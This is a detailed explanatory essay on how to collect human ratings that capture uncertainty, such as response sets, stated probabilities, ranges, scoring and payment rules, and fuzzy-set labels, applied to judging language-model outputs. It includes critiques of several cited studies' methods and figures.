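The reconstruction also simplifies raters' doubt by using the same β for every item in a task. If 95% of raters click "not toxic" and β is 0.3, the estimated share who accept "toxic" is 33.5%, which seems far too high for a comment like "Thanks, this was useful". The reconstruction also assumes that raters who clicked "toxic" never accept "not toxic", whereas in the example at the start of this section, 15 of the 55 raters who clicked "yes" also accepted "no".

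The tables documenting the reconstruction are also odd in that no reconstructed rater ever accepts both answers. With probability β, a rater who clicked the negative answer is given a response set containing only the positive answer, instead of both. This doesn't change the number of raters who accept "toxic", which determines whether a developer blocks a comment. But if the code follows the tables, it undercounts the raters who accept "not toxic", and the recommended measure of agreement uses both counts.

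Some of the reversals don't depend on raters' hidden doubts. On the fluency task, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave better estimates of how many summaries were fluent. The mistake added 0.28 to the error on a scale from 0 to 1. In that test β was 0 for people, so the researchers assumed that raters' clicks showed every answer they found acceptable. The mistake arose because the models answered forced-choice and response-set prompts differently, and the researchers had chosen a judge by its forced choices and then used its response sets. A developer could have avoided this by testing the judge's response sets against the clicks already collected, with no new human ratings.

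Developers with old forced-choice data could also ask a few raters both questions and use their answers to estimate the translation matrix. Guerdan and colleagues report that with only 100 pairs of answers (an appendix says 200), this worked almost as well as having complete response sets. However, they had to generate these pairs from the reconstructed data, in which β was the same for every item, as the estimate assumes. That is unlikely to be true of real raters, so the method may need many more pairs.

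### What a wide set can hide

A rater who ticks every box may have found every answer reasonable, or may not have read the item. As with a tie button, the choice is hard to prove wrong, so raters may satisfice.

According to the repository, even hasty response sets are good enough for choosing between judges, because raters' mistakes affect the human data but not the judges' answers. This is true only if the mistakes don't favour one of the judges. Suppose again that 70% of careful raters accept "yes" and 60% accept "no", but a fifth of all raters tick both boxes without reading. The observed shares rise to 76% and 68%.

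| Judge | Accepts Yes | Accepts No | Error against careful raters | Error against all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same response sets as careful raters | 70% | 60% | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Accepts too much | 80% | 75% | 0.0325 | 0.0065 |

The overly permissive judge now looks better than the perfect one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that such errors don't change the ranking under a certain condition. They note that their simulations met this condition because they created the judges with random variations unrelated to the raters' mistakes. Careless raters who tick every answer would violate the condition whenever some judges do the same.

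A requester can discourage unnecessary ticks by paying less for answers that include them. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) gives a payment rule for workers who select every answer that might be correct. The requester mixes in questions with known answers. Workers who leave out the correct answer to any of these questions receive only a minimum payment. The rest also receive a bonus, which shrinks by a fixed percentage for each extra box they ticked.

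Suppose the bonus is $1, each extra tick reduces it by 20%, and there is one such question. A worker who thinks the first answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the second a 40% chance would earn 60 cents on average by ticking only the first, but is certain of 80 cents by ticking both, so reporting the uncertainty earns more. If there were five such questions, a worker who ticked all three boxes on each would make ten extra ticks, and the bonus would fall to 11 cents.

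But if the chances are 95% and 5%, ticking only the first answer earns 95 cents on average and ticking both earns 80, so the worker does better by leaving out an answer that might be correct. The rule works only if workers believe each answer has either no chance of being correct or more than some minimum chance, here 20%. The paper proves that without such an assumption, no payment rule can ensure that honest workers earn the most on average.

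The rule also works only for questions with exactly one correct answer. The "muppet" reply doesn't have one, so the rule would penalize raters who followed the instructions and ticked both boxes. A developer can use clear-cut items to find raters who always tick everything, but not to check whether a rater who ticks many boxes on a contested item is sincere.

Careful raters can also tick several boxes for different reasons. The rater of the "muppet" reply ticks both because both are reasonable, but a rater who can't follow a proof might tick both "valid" and "invalid" only because they don't know which is right. For most tasks, Guerdan and colleagues told raters to select all options that "could reasonably apply", which doesn't clearly rule out ticking both from lack of knowledge. Their instruction for the conversation tasks is better because it adds that the options should reflect "different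 plausible interpretations of the rating criteria". An "unsure" button next to the boxes would also help.

### A set has no weights

Response sets lose some information that forced choice keeps. If all raters in one group think "yes" is much better but "no" is defensible, and all raters in another group find the two answers equally good, every rater in both groups will select both answers. Under forced choice, the first group would always choose "yes", while the second might split evenly.

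Raters might always select several answers. According to the repository, forced choice hides such doubt without removing it, while response sets let developers decide how to resolve it. That is fair when some items receive wider sets than others. But if raters tick both boxes on every item, every item has a vector of 100% and 100%, and no threshold can separate them.

A form could ask raters to mark every reasonable answer and then choose the best one. For the "muppet" reply, a rater might mark both answers and choose "no". This takes one more click, but the developer no longer has to assume which answer raters favor when they mark several. The choice doesn't show how much better a rater finds that answer than the others.

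### A separate question for each answer

On a select-all form, an empty box can mean that a rater rejected an answer or never read it. Kaplan, Yu and Williams (2025), in *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options*, list this problem among the drawbacks of select-all questions in surveys. People may also favour options near the top of the list. But these questions take up less space and need fewer clicks.

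The alternative is to ask a yes/no question about each possible answer. For the "muppet" reply, a rater would answer two questions, "Could someone reasonably call this toxic?" and "Could someone reasonably call this not toxic?" If the rater skips one, it shows up as a missing response instead of looking like a "no".

Survey researchers have for years compared select-all questions with yes/no questions about each option, mostly by asking people about their own lives and opinions. *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier experiments in which researchers preferred yes/no questions because the format seemed to make people think harder about each option. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the order of the options changed the results of select-all questions by an average of 3 percentage points across 21 surveys.

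People usually select more options when they answer yes or no to each one than when they check all that apply, but this may depend on the layout. Lewis and Sauro (2021), in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, found no difference when both formats appeared as grids. People selected more options only when each yes/no question appeared by itself. Replacing a list of checkboxes with a grid of yes/no buttons may therefore increase selections less than a developer expects.

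More "yes" answers aren't necessarily an improvement either. Pew Research Center compared the formats by asking 4,581 US adults about events such as losing a home to foreclosure, which either happened or didn't. Even so, it described working out which format was more accurate as the main challenge of such research. This is harder still with raters' judgments, because there is no record of which answers are reasonable. A rater who says "yes" to both questions about the "muppet" reply may have thought carefully about each, or may simply agree with whatever the form suggests.

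People may also keep treating answers as mutually exclusive when several can apply. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI labels for 392 conversations from HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests. Each conversation could belong to several categories. The researchers examined 91 cases in which the majority of three people disagreed with the majority of three language models about the user's intent. One recurring human mistake was to file a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, instead of judging whether it also fitted the definition they were given, such as non-violent crime.

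The models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) judged each category as a separate yes/no question and were unanimous more often than the people in all three categories tested. The format may not have caused this difference, since models and people differ in many other ways. But raters who are used to picking one label probably need an explicit reminder that saying "yes" to one answer doesn't rule out the others.

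Separate questions become tedious when the list is long. The raters of handwritten digits in the previous section had to answer ten questions about each image. For model responses, the extra work may matter less, because reading a 1,500-word itinerary takes much longer than clicking five buttons. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that response sets could even save effort on simple yes/no tasks, since raters would no longer struggle to choose between two reasonable answers, but they didn't test this with people.

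## Stated confidence and probability

A rater who ticks both "toxic" and "not toxic" for the "muppet" reply can't say that one answer is much more plausible than the other. A form that accepts numbers makes this possible by letting the rater report being 70% sure, divide 100 points among the possible answers, or mark the part of a scale where a response belongs. These numbers measure different things, although they look alike in a spreadsheet.

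### What each number refers to

Suppose a rater has skimmed the two itineraries for a week in Japan and leans toward A. Four devices could record the doubt:

| Device | Question | Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating after the choice | How sure are you of your choice? | A, 70% | The choice of A has a 70% chance of being right |
| Slider from 0 to 100 | How likely is it that A is better? | 70 | A has a 70% chance of being better |
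| Probabilities for several answers | How likely is each answer? | A 70%, B 20%, equal 10% | Each answer has its own probability, and they add up to 100% |
| Range on a scale | Between which points does A belong? | 60 to 80 | The rater can't place A's quality more precisely |

The confidence rating and the slider give the same number only if the rater chose A. A rater who is 70% sure of B would put the slider at 30. With two possible answers, a confidence rating below 50% makes no sense, because a rater who thinks their choice is probably wrong should switch. Many forms also use words such as "fairly sure", so the developer has to guess whether that means 60% or 90%.

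A slider, like a single "tie" button, gives raters only one way to answer both when two poems are equally good and when they can't follow either of two proofs. In both cases they would set it to 50. Separate probabilities for each outcome can distinguish these cases. A rater might give a 5% chance to each poem being better and 90% to "equally good", but a 45% chance to each proof being better and 10% to "equally good".

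The two numbers in a range are positions on the quality scale, not probabilities, and the width of the range shows how precisely the rater can place the response. None of the four devices records how hard the rater found the choice, which some instruments measure separately.

"Right" also needs a definition. A proof is either valid or invalid, so "70% sure" has a clear meaning there. For a comparison of two poems, it could mean that the rater expects to keep the same preference after another reading, or that about seven in ten people would agree, so the form has to specify which meaning applies.

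Some 0–100 scores from people measure how confident a model sounds, not how confident the rater is. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), ten native speakers of each language used sliders from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct" to judge, from the phrasing alone, how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct. A rater who knows an answer is wrong should still choose 95 if the model sounds certain.

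*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had Mechanical Turk workers give scores from 0 to 100 to uncertain phrases written by models. The researchers identified workers who reliably followed the instructions, set upper and lower limits from their scores, and dropped all answers outside those limits. This filtering is reasonable for finding out what a phrase usually conveys, but it would be a bad way to treat raters' own confidence, because it would remove the answers of unusually doubtful raters.

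### Probabilities for several answers

Collins and colleagues, whose example of the 51% majority appeared earlier, built a form that lets each rater supply a soft label. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, six of them animals and four of them vehicles. For each image, the rater

1. picks the most likely category and types a probability from 0 to 100,
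2. can add the second most likely category, also with a probability, and
3. ticks every category that the image definitely does not show.

The team stopped at two categories because an earlier project had collected about 51 single votes per image, and for 77% of the images the votes fell on only two categories.

Suppose a rater gives 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile". The developer has to distribute the other 10% among the remaining categories. Dividing it equally among all eight gives each 1.25%, including "frog". If the rater has ruled out the six animals, the developer can instead give 5% each to "airplane" and "ship", the only categories left. Collins and colleagues used this second method for their published labels.

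Raters in a hurry can leave the ruled-out boxes empty. If a rater gave 100% to "truck" but ticked only some of the other categories, the researchers assumed that the unticked ones were still possible and moved roughly a tenth of the probability to them. A hasty rater who is certain therefore looks less certain than a careful one.

In the study, 248 raters labeled 1,000 images, most of them chosen because earlier voters had disagreed about them. Each image got about 6 soft labels, compared with 51 votes in the earlier project. Image-recognition networks trained on either set predicted the distribution of votes on new images about equally well, with an error of 1.37 for the soft labels and 1.33 for the votes, a difference within the margin of error. The soft labels did clearly better when the researchers used only one rater's answer per image. On deliberately manipulated images, the error was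 then 12.6 with a soft label and 19.2 with a single vote.

A soft label took a median of 32 seconds and a vote about 1.8 seconds. Six raters giving soft labels therefore spent 192 seconds per image in total, about twice the 92 seconds that 51 raters spent voting. Collins and colleagues call this a significant limitation.

For long model responses, collecting soft labels could instead take less time than collecting votes. If a rater needs four minutes to read two itineraries, six soft labels would take about 27 minutes in total and 51 votes nearly three and a half hours. This assumes that six soft labels would again be as useful as 51 votes, which results from labeling photographs can't establish.

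It is also unclear how much the probabilities themselves contributed. When the researchers ignored them in one test and split the label equally between the two categories a rater had named, the error rose from 1.281 to 1.300 (each ±0.06). They conclude that the probabilities provide a useful signal, but the difference is too small to support that firmly. Naming two plausible categories takes an estimated two fifths of the time, so a developer might get most of the benefit from a short response set.

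Answers were fairly stable. Each rater saw two images twice, and about 7% of raters changed their most likely category. Those who kept the same category changed its probability by an average of 6%.

### Ranges against examples

On a scale without examples, two raters who are equally confident may give different numbers, such as 60 and 75. In *Goldilocks*, Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021) tried to reduce this problem by placing examples on the scale. They also had raters give a range instead of a point.

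Suppose a scale measures how toxic online comments are and already has example comments at 20, 40, 60 and 80. The rater drags a left handle up from the bottom, passes the example at 20 because the new comment is clearly more toxic, and stops at 40 because they can't tell the new comment apart from that example. The rater then drags a right handle down from the top, passes the example at 80, and stops at 60. The new comment gets a range of 40 to 60 and is added to the examples that rater sees for later items.

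The range covers the examples that the rater can't distinguish from the new comment. It doesn't give a probability, 95% or otherwise, that the comment's "true" toxicity lies between 40 and 60. If two comments have overlapping ranges, the developer concludes that the rater can't tell which is more toxic.

The researchers first tested the examples without the ranges. Mechanical Turk workers rated the toxicity of comments, how filling photographed food would be, and the ages of people in portraits. They placed each item at a single point on a scale marked with either example items or written labels such as "somewhat toxic". Ten workers rated each item, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard error of their ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

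| Task | Disagreement with written labels | Disagreement with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 0.073 | 0.064 |
| How filling food looks | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| Age from portraits | 0.028 | 0.044 |

Examples reduced disagreement by about 13% for toxicity and food but increased it by about 60% for age. Everyone already knows what "40 years old" means, and a portrait of a 40-year-old is less precise than the number. "Helpful" is more like "toxic" than like an age, so examples may well help raters of model responses, but the study didn't include any model responses.

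In a separate experiment, workers set ranges, while other workers compared every pair of items and marked one as higher or the two as indistinguishable. The researchers then measured how well ranges and single points predicted these comparisons, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Ranges scored 0.33 for toxicity and 0.42 for food, while single points scored 0.37 and 0.45. The advantage is small, and part of it may come from the examples shown on the scale for ranges, since the scale for single points had only written labels.

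Ranges did much better than the common shortcut of using disagreement between raters to measure how uncertain an item is. Chen and colleagues computed a confidence interval for each item from different workers' points and treated overlapping intervals as ties. Among pairs of comments that people could distinguish, this method wrongly marked 43.5% as ties, compared with 22.1% for ranges. For food, the figures were 68.1% and 30.9%. The width of the ranges was also almost unrelated to how much raters disagreed, which is more evidence that developers can't infer individual raters' uncertainty from disagreement between them.

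The extra information takes longer to collect. Workers needed a median of 592.5 seconds to learn the range method and rate ten comments, compared with 238 seconds for single points. For food, the times were 429.5 and 307.5 seconds. The range method is still quicker than collecting both single points and a full set of comparisons, which would take 740 seconds for comments and 821 for food.

### Are raters calibrated?

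A rater is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, 70% of the judgments they call 70% certain should be correct. Researchers can check this only where they know the right answer, so the evidence comes from factual questions and is of little use for assessing calibration on preferences.

Few studies ask people for probabilities while they judge a language model's answers. The most useful is *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), in which 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a probability for their answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about it, and then gave a new probability. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 directly, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

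Before the conversation, participants were right 55% of the time. When they said they were doing more than guessing, they were right 60% of the time, so their confidence was only slightly informative. After the conversation, they typically gave the model's answer a probability of 81%, up from 53%, although it was right only 75% of the time. Their final accuracy was 71%, slightly lower than if they had accepted every answer from the model.

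The conversations helped participants somewhat to recognise errors. Participants typically multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong, so they became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong.

Half the participants had first read arguments from the model for both answers. They moved less toward the model's answer and did better when that answer was wrong. Yet their probabilities scored worse on average (0.376 compared with 0.329, where lower is better). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other half deferring more confidently to a model that was usually right.

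Calibration alone is not enough to judge raters. If a model is right 75% of the time, a rater who gives every answer 75% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are wrong. As models improve, such a rater can stay calibrated by raising that number to 90% or 95%. A developer also needs to check whether raters give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

More time doesn't necessarily solve this. In a second study, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each. They set a probability slider before seeing the answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Their final accuracy was 73% or 74%, depending on whether they had received AI-written research advice, while the model was again right 75% of the time.

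Those models date from 2023. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used responses from Google's more recent Gemini models but didn't measure people's confidence. In that study, 475 crowd workers checked whether individual sentences were accurate. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

Raters could answer "can't confidently assess", but the instructions asked them to try to avoid this. The researchers counted that answer as wrong, so guessing could only improve a rater's measured accuracy. The average accuracy of 75.1% therefore doesn't show whether raters knew which quarter of their answers were unreliable.

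The study did measure the AI fact-checker's confidence, by running it 50 times per sentence and taking the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. This measure was fairly well calibrated. On the 280 sentences where it was 62% or lower, majority votes from people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues raised overall accuracy to 89.3% by using people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest.

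A developer could also try the reverse and send items to an expert when crowd workers are unsure. That would work only if the workers' confidence tracks their accuracy, which the developer has to test for each task. The developer can partly correct for miscalibration. If a rater is right on only 75 of 100 test items that they called 90% certain, the developer can read that rater's "90%" as roughly 75%. But even 100 items leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and few raters will judge that many test items at each level of confidence.

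### Paying for an honest probability

Raters may also knowingly misreport how unsure they are, for instance because they think confident workers get more work. A proper scoring rule removes this motive because raters score best on average when they report the probability they actually believe.

The Brier rule, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the best-known example. The rater reports a probability r that an answer is correct. The loss is (1 − r)² if it is correct and r² if it isn't. A rater who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a loss of

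0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

By claiming certainty, the same rater would lose nothing 70% of the time and 1 point 30% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.30. More generally, if the rater believes b and reports r, the expected loss is

b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

The rater's report doesn't affect the first part. The second part is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if the report equals the rater's belief.

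| Report of a rater who believes 70% | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

Scoring rules that look fair can reward raters for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose the loss is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, so that a rater who reports 70% loses 0.3 if the answer is correct and 0.7 if it isn't. A rater who believes the probability is 70% then expects to lose 0.42 by reporting it honestly, but only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

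The Brier rule penalizes large exaggerations much more than small ones. If a developer pays $1 minus the loss for each test item, a rater who is 70% sure loses 9 cents on average by claiming certainty instead of reporting 70%, but only 1 cent by reporting 80%. One cent may not be enough to make anyone think carefully about whether they are 70% or 80% sure. The rule also can't make raters calibrated, because it rewards them for reporting what they believe even if they are badly overconfident.

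Recchia and colleagues offered bonuses in two studies, but neither bonus tested whether a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities, would improve raters' probabilities. In the first study, participants could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their way of questioning the model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate. Nobody earned it, and telling people about it made no difference to their calibration. In the second study, some freelancers received $15 per correct answer. The analysis counted an answer as correct if the participant gave the right option more than 50%. If the bonus followed the same rule, giving the right option 51% paid as much as giving it 99%.

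### Paying people to skip

A developer who doesn't need exact probabilities can use a payment rule that encourages raters to skip questions when their confidence falls below a threshold. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed such a rule for questions with one correct answer. Like the rule for ticking several answers, it relies on hidden test questions with known answers.

In their example with three test questions, the reward starts at 10 cents, doubles for each correct answer, and stays the same for each skipped question. A single wrong answer reduces it to zero. The maximum is 80 cents. A worker who is 60% sure of an answer should give it, because a 60% chance of doubling the reward multiplies its expected value by 1.2. A worker who is 40% sure should skip, because answering would multiply the expected value by 0.8.

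This version has a threshold of 50%, so it is of little use for comparing two responses. A rater who answers at random has a 50% chance of being right and earns as much on average as one who skips. For a threshold of 75%, each correct answer should multiply the reward by 1/0.75, or 4/3. With the same maximum of 80 cents, the reward would then start at 33.75 cents.

Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only rule that both makes skipping below the threshold and answering above it the best strategy and pays the minimum to a worker who gets every attempted test question wrong. A simpler rule adds the payments instead of multiplying them. With the threshold at 50%, it might pay 26.7 cents for each correct answer, 13.3 cents for each skip and nothing for errors. This rule also encourages honest skipping, but a worker who answers three two-option test questions at random earns 40 cents on average,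 compared with 10 cents under the multiplying rule.

The method can also cover several levels of confidence. The following multipliers satisfy Shah and Zhou's formulas for thresholds of 60% and 80%:

| Answer | If correct | If wrong | Expected at 50% sure | Expected at 70% sure | Expected at 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" (skip) | 1 | 1 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Moderately sure" | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.90 | **1.10** | 1.30 |
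| "Absolutely sure" | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.05 | **1.35** |

The best choice, in bold, depends on the worker's true confidence. Shah and Zhou prefer a few levels like these to exact percentages because people find coarse judgments easier and make them more consistently.

They tested both versions on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks involving images, text and speech. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form with a fixed payment per correct answer, 35 could skip questions, and 35 could also state their confidence. Workers who could skip or state their confidence made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and their more confident answers were more often right. In the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes also usually had fewer errors when workers could skip, often half as many or fewer. Total payments were about the same or lower.

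The experiments don't show that the multiplying rule caused the improvement. The ordinary form had neither the rule nor an "I'm not sure" button, and the button alone might have helped, whatever the payment rule. Shah and Zhou call the tests preliminary. They don't expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to affect the results much, because workers who do only a few tasks can't fully understand the incentives.

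The rule can also penalize careful workers harshly. Someone who is right 95% of the time and answers ten test questions has a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong and losing the whole bonus. A cautious worker might therefore skip questions they could answer well, and a mistake in the requester's answer key would cost honest workers their bonus. Shah and Zhou extend the theory to workers who dislike risk, but a requester would have to know how much they dislike it.

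### When there is no right answer

A scoring rule evaluates a stated probability against a known outcome, but there is no such outcome for judgments like which of two poems is better. The usual substitute is to pay raters for agreeing with the majority, which penalizes minority opinions.

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to avoid this. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many other people will choose each option. Raters score higher for answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of raters call the "muppet" reply toxic, but the raters' average prediction was 25%. "Toxic" then scores the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.25, or 0.47, and "not toxic" scores the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.75, or −0.22, so the minority scores higher. Raters also score higher for accurate predictions.

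The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. A rater who finds the reply toxic tends to expect more "toxic" ratings than a rater who doesn't. The first rater would therefore think the group probably underestimates how common "toxic" will be, so the honest answer seems most likely to be rewarded. In theory, this works for a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and update them rationally. Real raters would mostly have to trust the requester's claim that honest answers are rewarded.

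Like any forced choice, it also leaves out how sure each rater is, unless the form adds options such as "probably toxic".

A developer can also ask raters only for the prediction: "How many of 100 other workers would choose A?" The developer can check the prediction against the workers' actual choices even when the original question has no right answer, so the Brier rule's squared error applies again. If a rater predicts that 60 will choose A and 70 do, the loss is (0.6 − 0.7)², or 0.01.

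A rater's prediction of how other workers will choose describes the crowd rather than the rater's own doubt. A mathematician may be certain that proof B is valid and still predict that 80 of 100 workers will choose proof A because it looks more polished. Such a prediction is useful only to a developer who wants evidence about a community's views.

Collins and colleagues combined the two questions by also telling raters to consider how 100 crowd workers might respond, which earlier research had found to produce more representative answers. The rater's 70% for "truck" may therefore reflect personal doubt, an expectation that others will disagree, or a mixture. The instruction may partly explain why their soft labels resembled the earlier votes. A form with separate fields for "my answer" and "other people's answers" would avoid this ambiguity.

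### A rubric with two thresholds

Points, instructions and pay can each push raters toward a different answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a language model to sound confident only when it was likely to be right. They then presented its answers to human raters as a trivia game. Raters accepted or rejected answers from a "teammate", without looking anything up, and the instructions listed these points:

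| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +1 | −1 |
| Reject | −0.5 | +1 |

Let p be the probability that the answer is correct. Accepting it earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 points on average. Rejecting it earns (1 − p) − 0.5p, or 1 − 1.5p. The two are equal when 3.5p = 2, so p is about 57%. A rater who wants the most points should accept an answer only when p is above that level.

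Raters were also instructed to reject an answer if they thought it was less than 50% likely to be right, which suggests they should accept it otherwise. But a rater who thinks an answer has a 55% chance of being right would expect more points for rejecting it (0.175) than for accepting it (0.10).

According to the same page, raters' final payment depended on the quality of their work, not on their score, and they could earn a 50% bonus after unspecified quality checks. A rater who noticed the conflicting thresholds could not know which one a checker would apply.

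The conflict also affects the confidence slider that followed each choice. Raters used it to show how sure they were about accepting or rejecting an answer, not how likely the answer was to be right. Raters who follow the 50% instruction will be least sure about answers with a 50% chance of being right, while raters who try to maximize their points will be least sure at 57%. The second group should reject a 50% answer fairly firmly, because rejecting it earns 0.25 points on average and accepting it earns zero. A low slider setting could therefore mean a probability near 50% or near 57%, depending on which rule the rater followed.

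This probably doesn't overturn the study's main result. Raters had the same instructions for both models, and they accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the retrained one. But only five people took part, and the number of accepted answers would depend on each rater's threshold.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues wanted raters to treat accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a correct one, so the 57% threshold suits their purpose. They could have kept the points and changed the instruction to match them. For a 50% threshold, they could have deducted a full point for either mistake. A more flexible form would ask how likely the answer is to be right and let the developer apply any threshold afterwards.

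## Hesitation reported separately or read from behaviour

A form that asks only how likely an answer is to be right can't distinguish a rater who has weighed a lot of evidence from one who has almost none. Suppose two raters compare two itineraries for Japan and both answer 50%. One spent an hour checking trains and hotels and found nine points in favour of each, while the other read only the headings.

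If each itinerary starts with one imaginary point, a rater who knows nothing begins at 50%. The first rater then has ten points on each side, and one more discovery in favour of A moves their probability to 11/21, or 52%. The second rater has only the imaginary points, so the same discovery moves theirs to 2/3, or 67%. A developer can treat the first rater's answer as a close call, but should have someone else judge the pair after the second rater's.

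Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. A probability gives only the balance, so a form needs a second number to record the weight.

### Support, opposition and hesitation

A fuzzy set lets something belong to a category by degrees, so a response might be "good" to degree 0.7. Intuitionistic fuzzy sets, which Krassimir Atanassov introduced in 1986, add a separate degree to which it does not belong. Write μ for the support a rater gives a response and ν for the opposition. The two can't add up to more than 1, and whatever remains is hesitation:

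π = 1 − μ − ν

A rater who answers (0.5, 0.5, 0) is evenly split between support and opposition, with no doubt, while one who answers (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has hardly any opinion yet. *A Model-Based Fuzzy Analysis of Questionnaires* (2019) represents such answers as ranges from μ (support) to μ + π (support plus hesitation). The first answer is then the single point 0.5, and the second is the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

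The format doesn't suit every kind of doubt because support and opposition can't add up to more than 1. A rater who finds a poem both very funny and very offensive can't enter 0.8 for both support and opposition.

### Du's labels for response pairs

Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, applies this idea to comparisons of model responses. Raters set two sliders for each response, one for support and one for opposition, both from 0 to 100%, and the form calculates and displays the hesitation. The guidelines give example values for support, opposition and hesitation, in that order: (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for a clear preference, (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) for uncertainty and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for a neutral view.

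The guidelines also tell raters that they can support a response weakly without opposing it. But a rater who is certain that a response is bland might then enter 20% support and 10% opposition, and the form would record the remaining 70% as hesitation. A rater who forgets the second slider would also look hesitant.

To combine several raters' answers, Du multiplies each rater's support and opposition by a weight and adds up the results. The weight depends on the rater's consistency, expertise and agreement with others. The method doesn't require the weights to add up to 1. If five raters all answer (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and each has a weight of 1, the combined answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the method erases the distinction it is supposed to keep between hesitating and being evenly split. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights would fix this.

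A second formula, for averaging one rater's answers, looks like a misprint. It gives an average support of 0.2 for two identical answers that each have a support of 0.8.

### Checking the reported gains

Du compared the sliders with a forced choice and a five-point scale:

| | Forced choice | Five-point scale | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Agreement with own answers a week later | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
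| Seconds per example | 45.2 | 52.8 | 38.1 |
| Win rate of a model trained on the labels | 62.3% | 65.1% | 69.9% |

The main results are a 12.3% higher win rate (7.6 percentage points) and 15.7% less annotation time (7.1 seconds) than with forced choice.

Fifteen professional annotators took part, five for each method. Each group labelled 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering general assistance, safety and summaries. Du writes that all groups labelled the same examples, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% overlap Du also reports.

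With five people per method, the time saved could reflect who was in which group. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people judged 60 pairs of short stories, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. One unusually quick reader in Du's slider group could account for the whole 7.1 seconds. Surprisingly, raters set four sliders faster than they clicked one button. Du suggests this was because they no longer had to agonise over close decisions, which is possible, but the experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

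The agreement scores may not be comparable either. For sliders, Du adds up the distances between all pairs of raters' answers, divides by k(k − 1) for k raters, and subtracts the result from 1. There are only k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the formula halves the average distance. Suppose three of five raters enter (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for a response and two enter (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which are Du's own examples of clear preference and clear rejection. Each of the six opposed pairs is 0.7 apart, so the agreement is 1 − 4.2/20, or 0.79, the same as the average in the table. If Du used this formula for the sliders, a score of 0.79 could come from a group that is firmly split.

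Du gives even less information about the win rate. The paper doesn't name the trained model or the baseline, or say who judged the contests or how many there were. It includes no significance tests or margins of error. Du also reports a correlation of −0.73 between hesitation and annotation quality, but the formula for the paper's only quality score subtracts hesitation. If Du used that score, the formula itself produces some of the correlation.

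The sliders may work, but the description gives too little detail for a developer to expect similar gains or for another team to repeat the experiment.

### Belief functions and subjective logic

Belief functions, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, are an older way to represent missing evidence. They divide a total of 1 among sets of answers instead of single answers. Any part of that total that a person can't assign to a narrower set goes to the set of all possible answers.

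*Real bird dataset with imprecise and uncertain values* (Thierry, Hoarau and colleagues, 2022) presents answers of this kind from crowd workers in France, who looked at photographs of birds, ticked one or more names and chose one of seven levels of certainty. If a worker ticks "carrion crow" and "rook" and chooses "rather certain", the fifth level, the researchers convert that level to (5 − 1)/(7 − 1), or 0.67. They assign this value to "carrion crow or rook" and the remaining 0.33 to the whole list of names.

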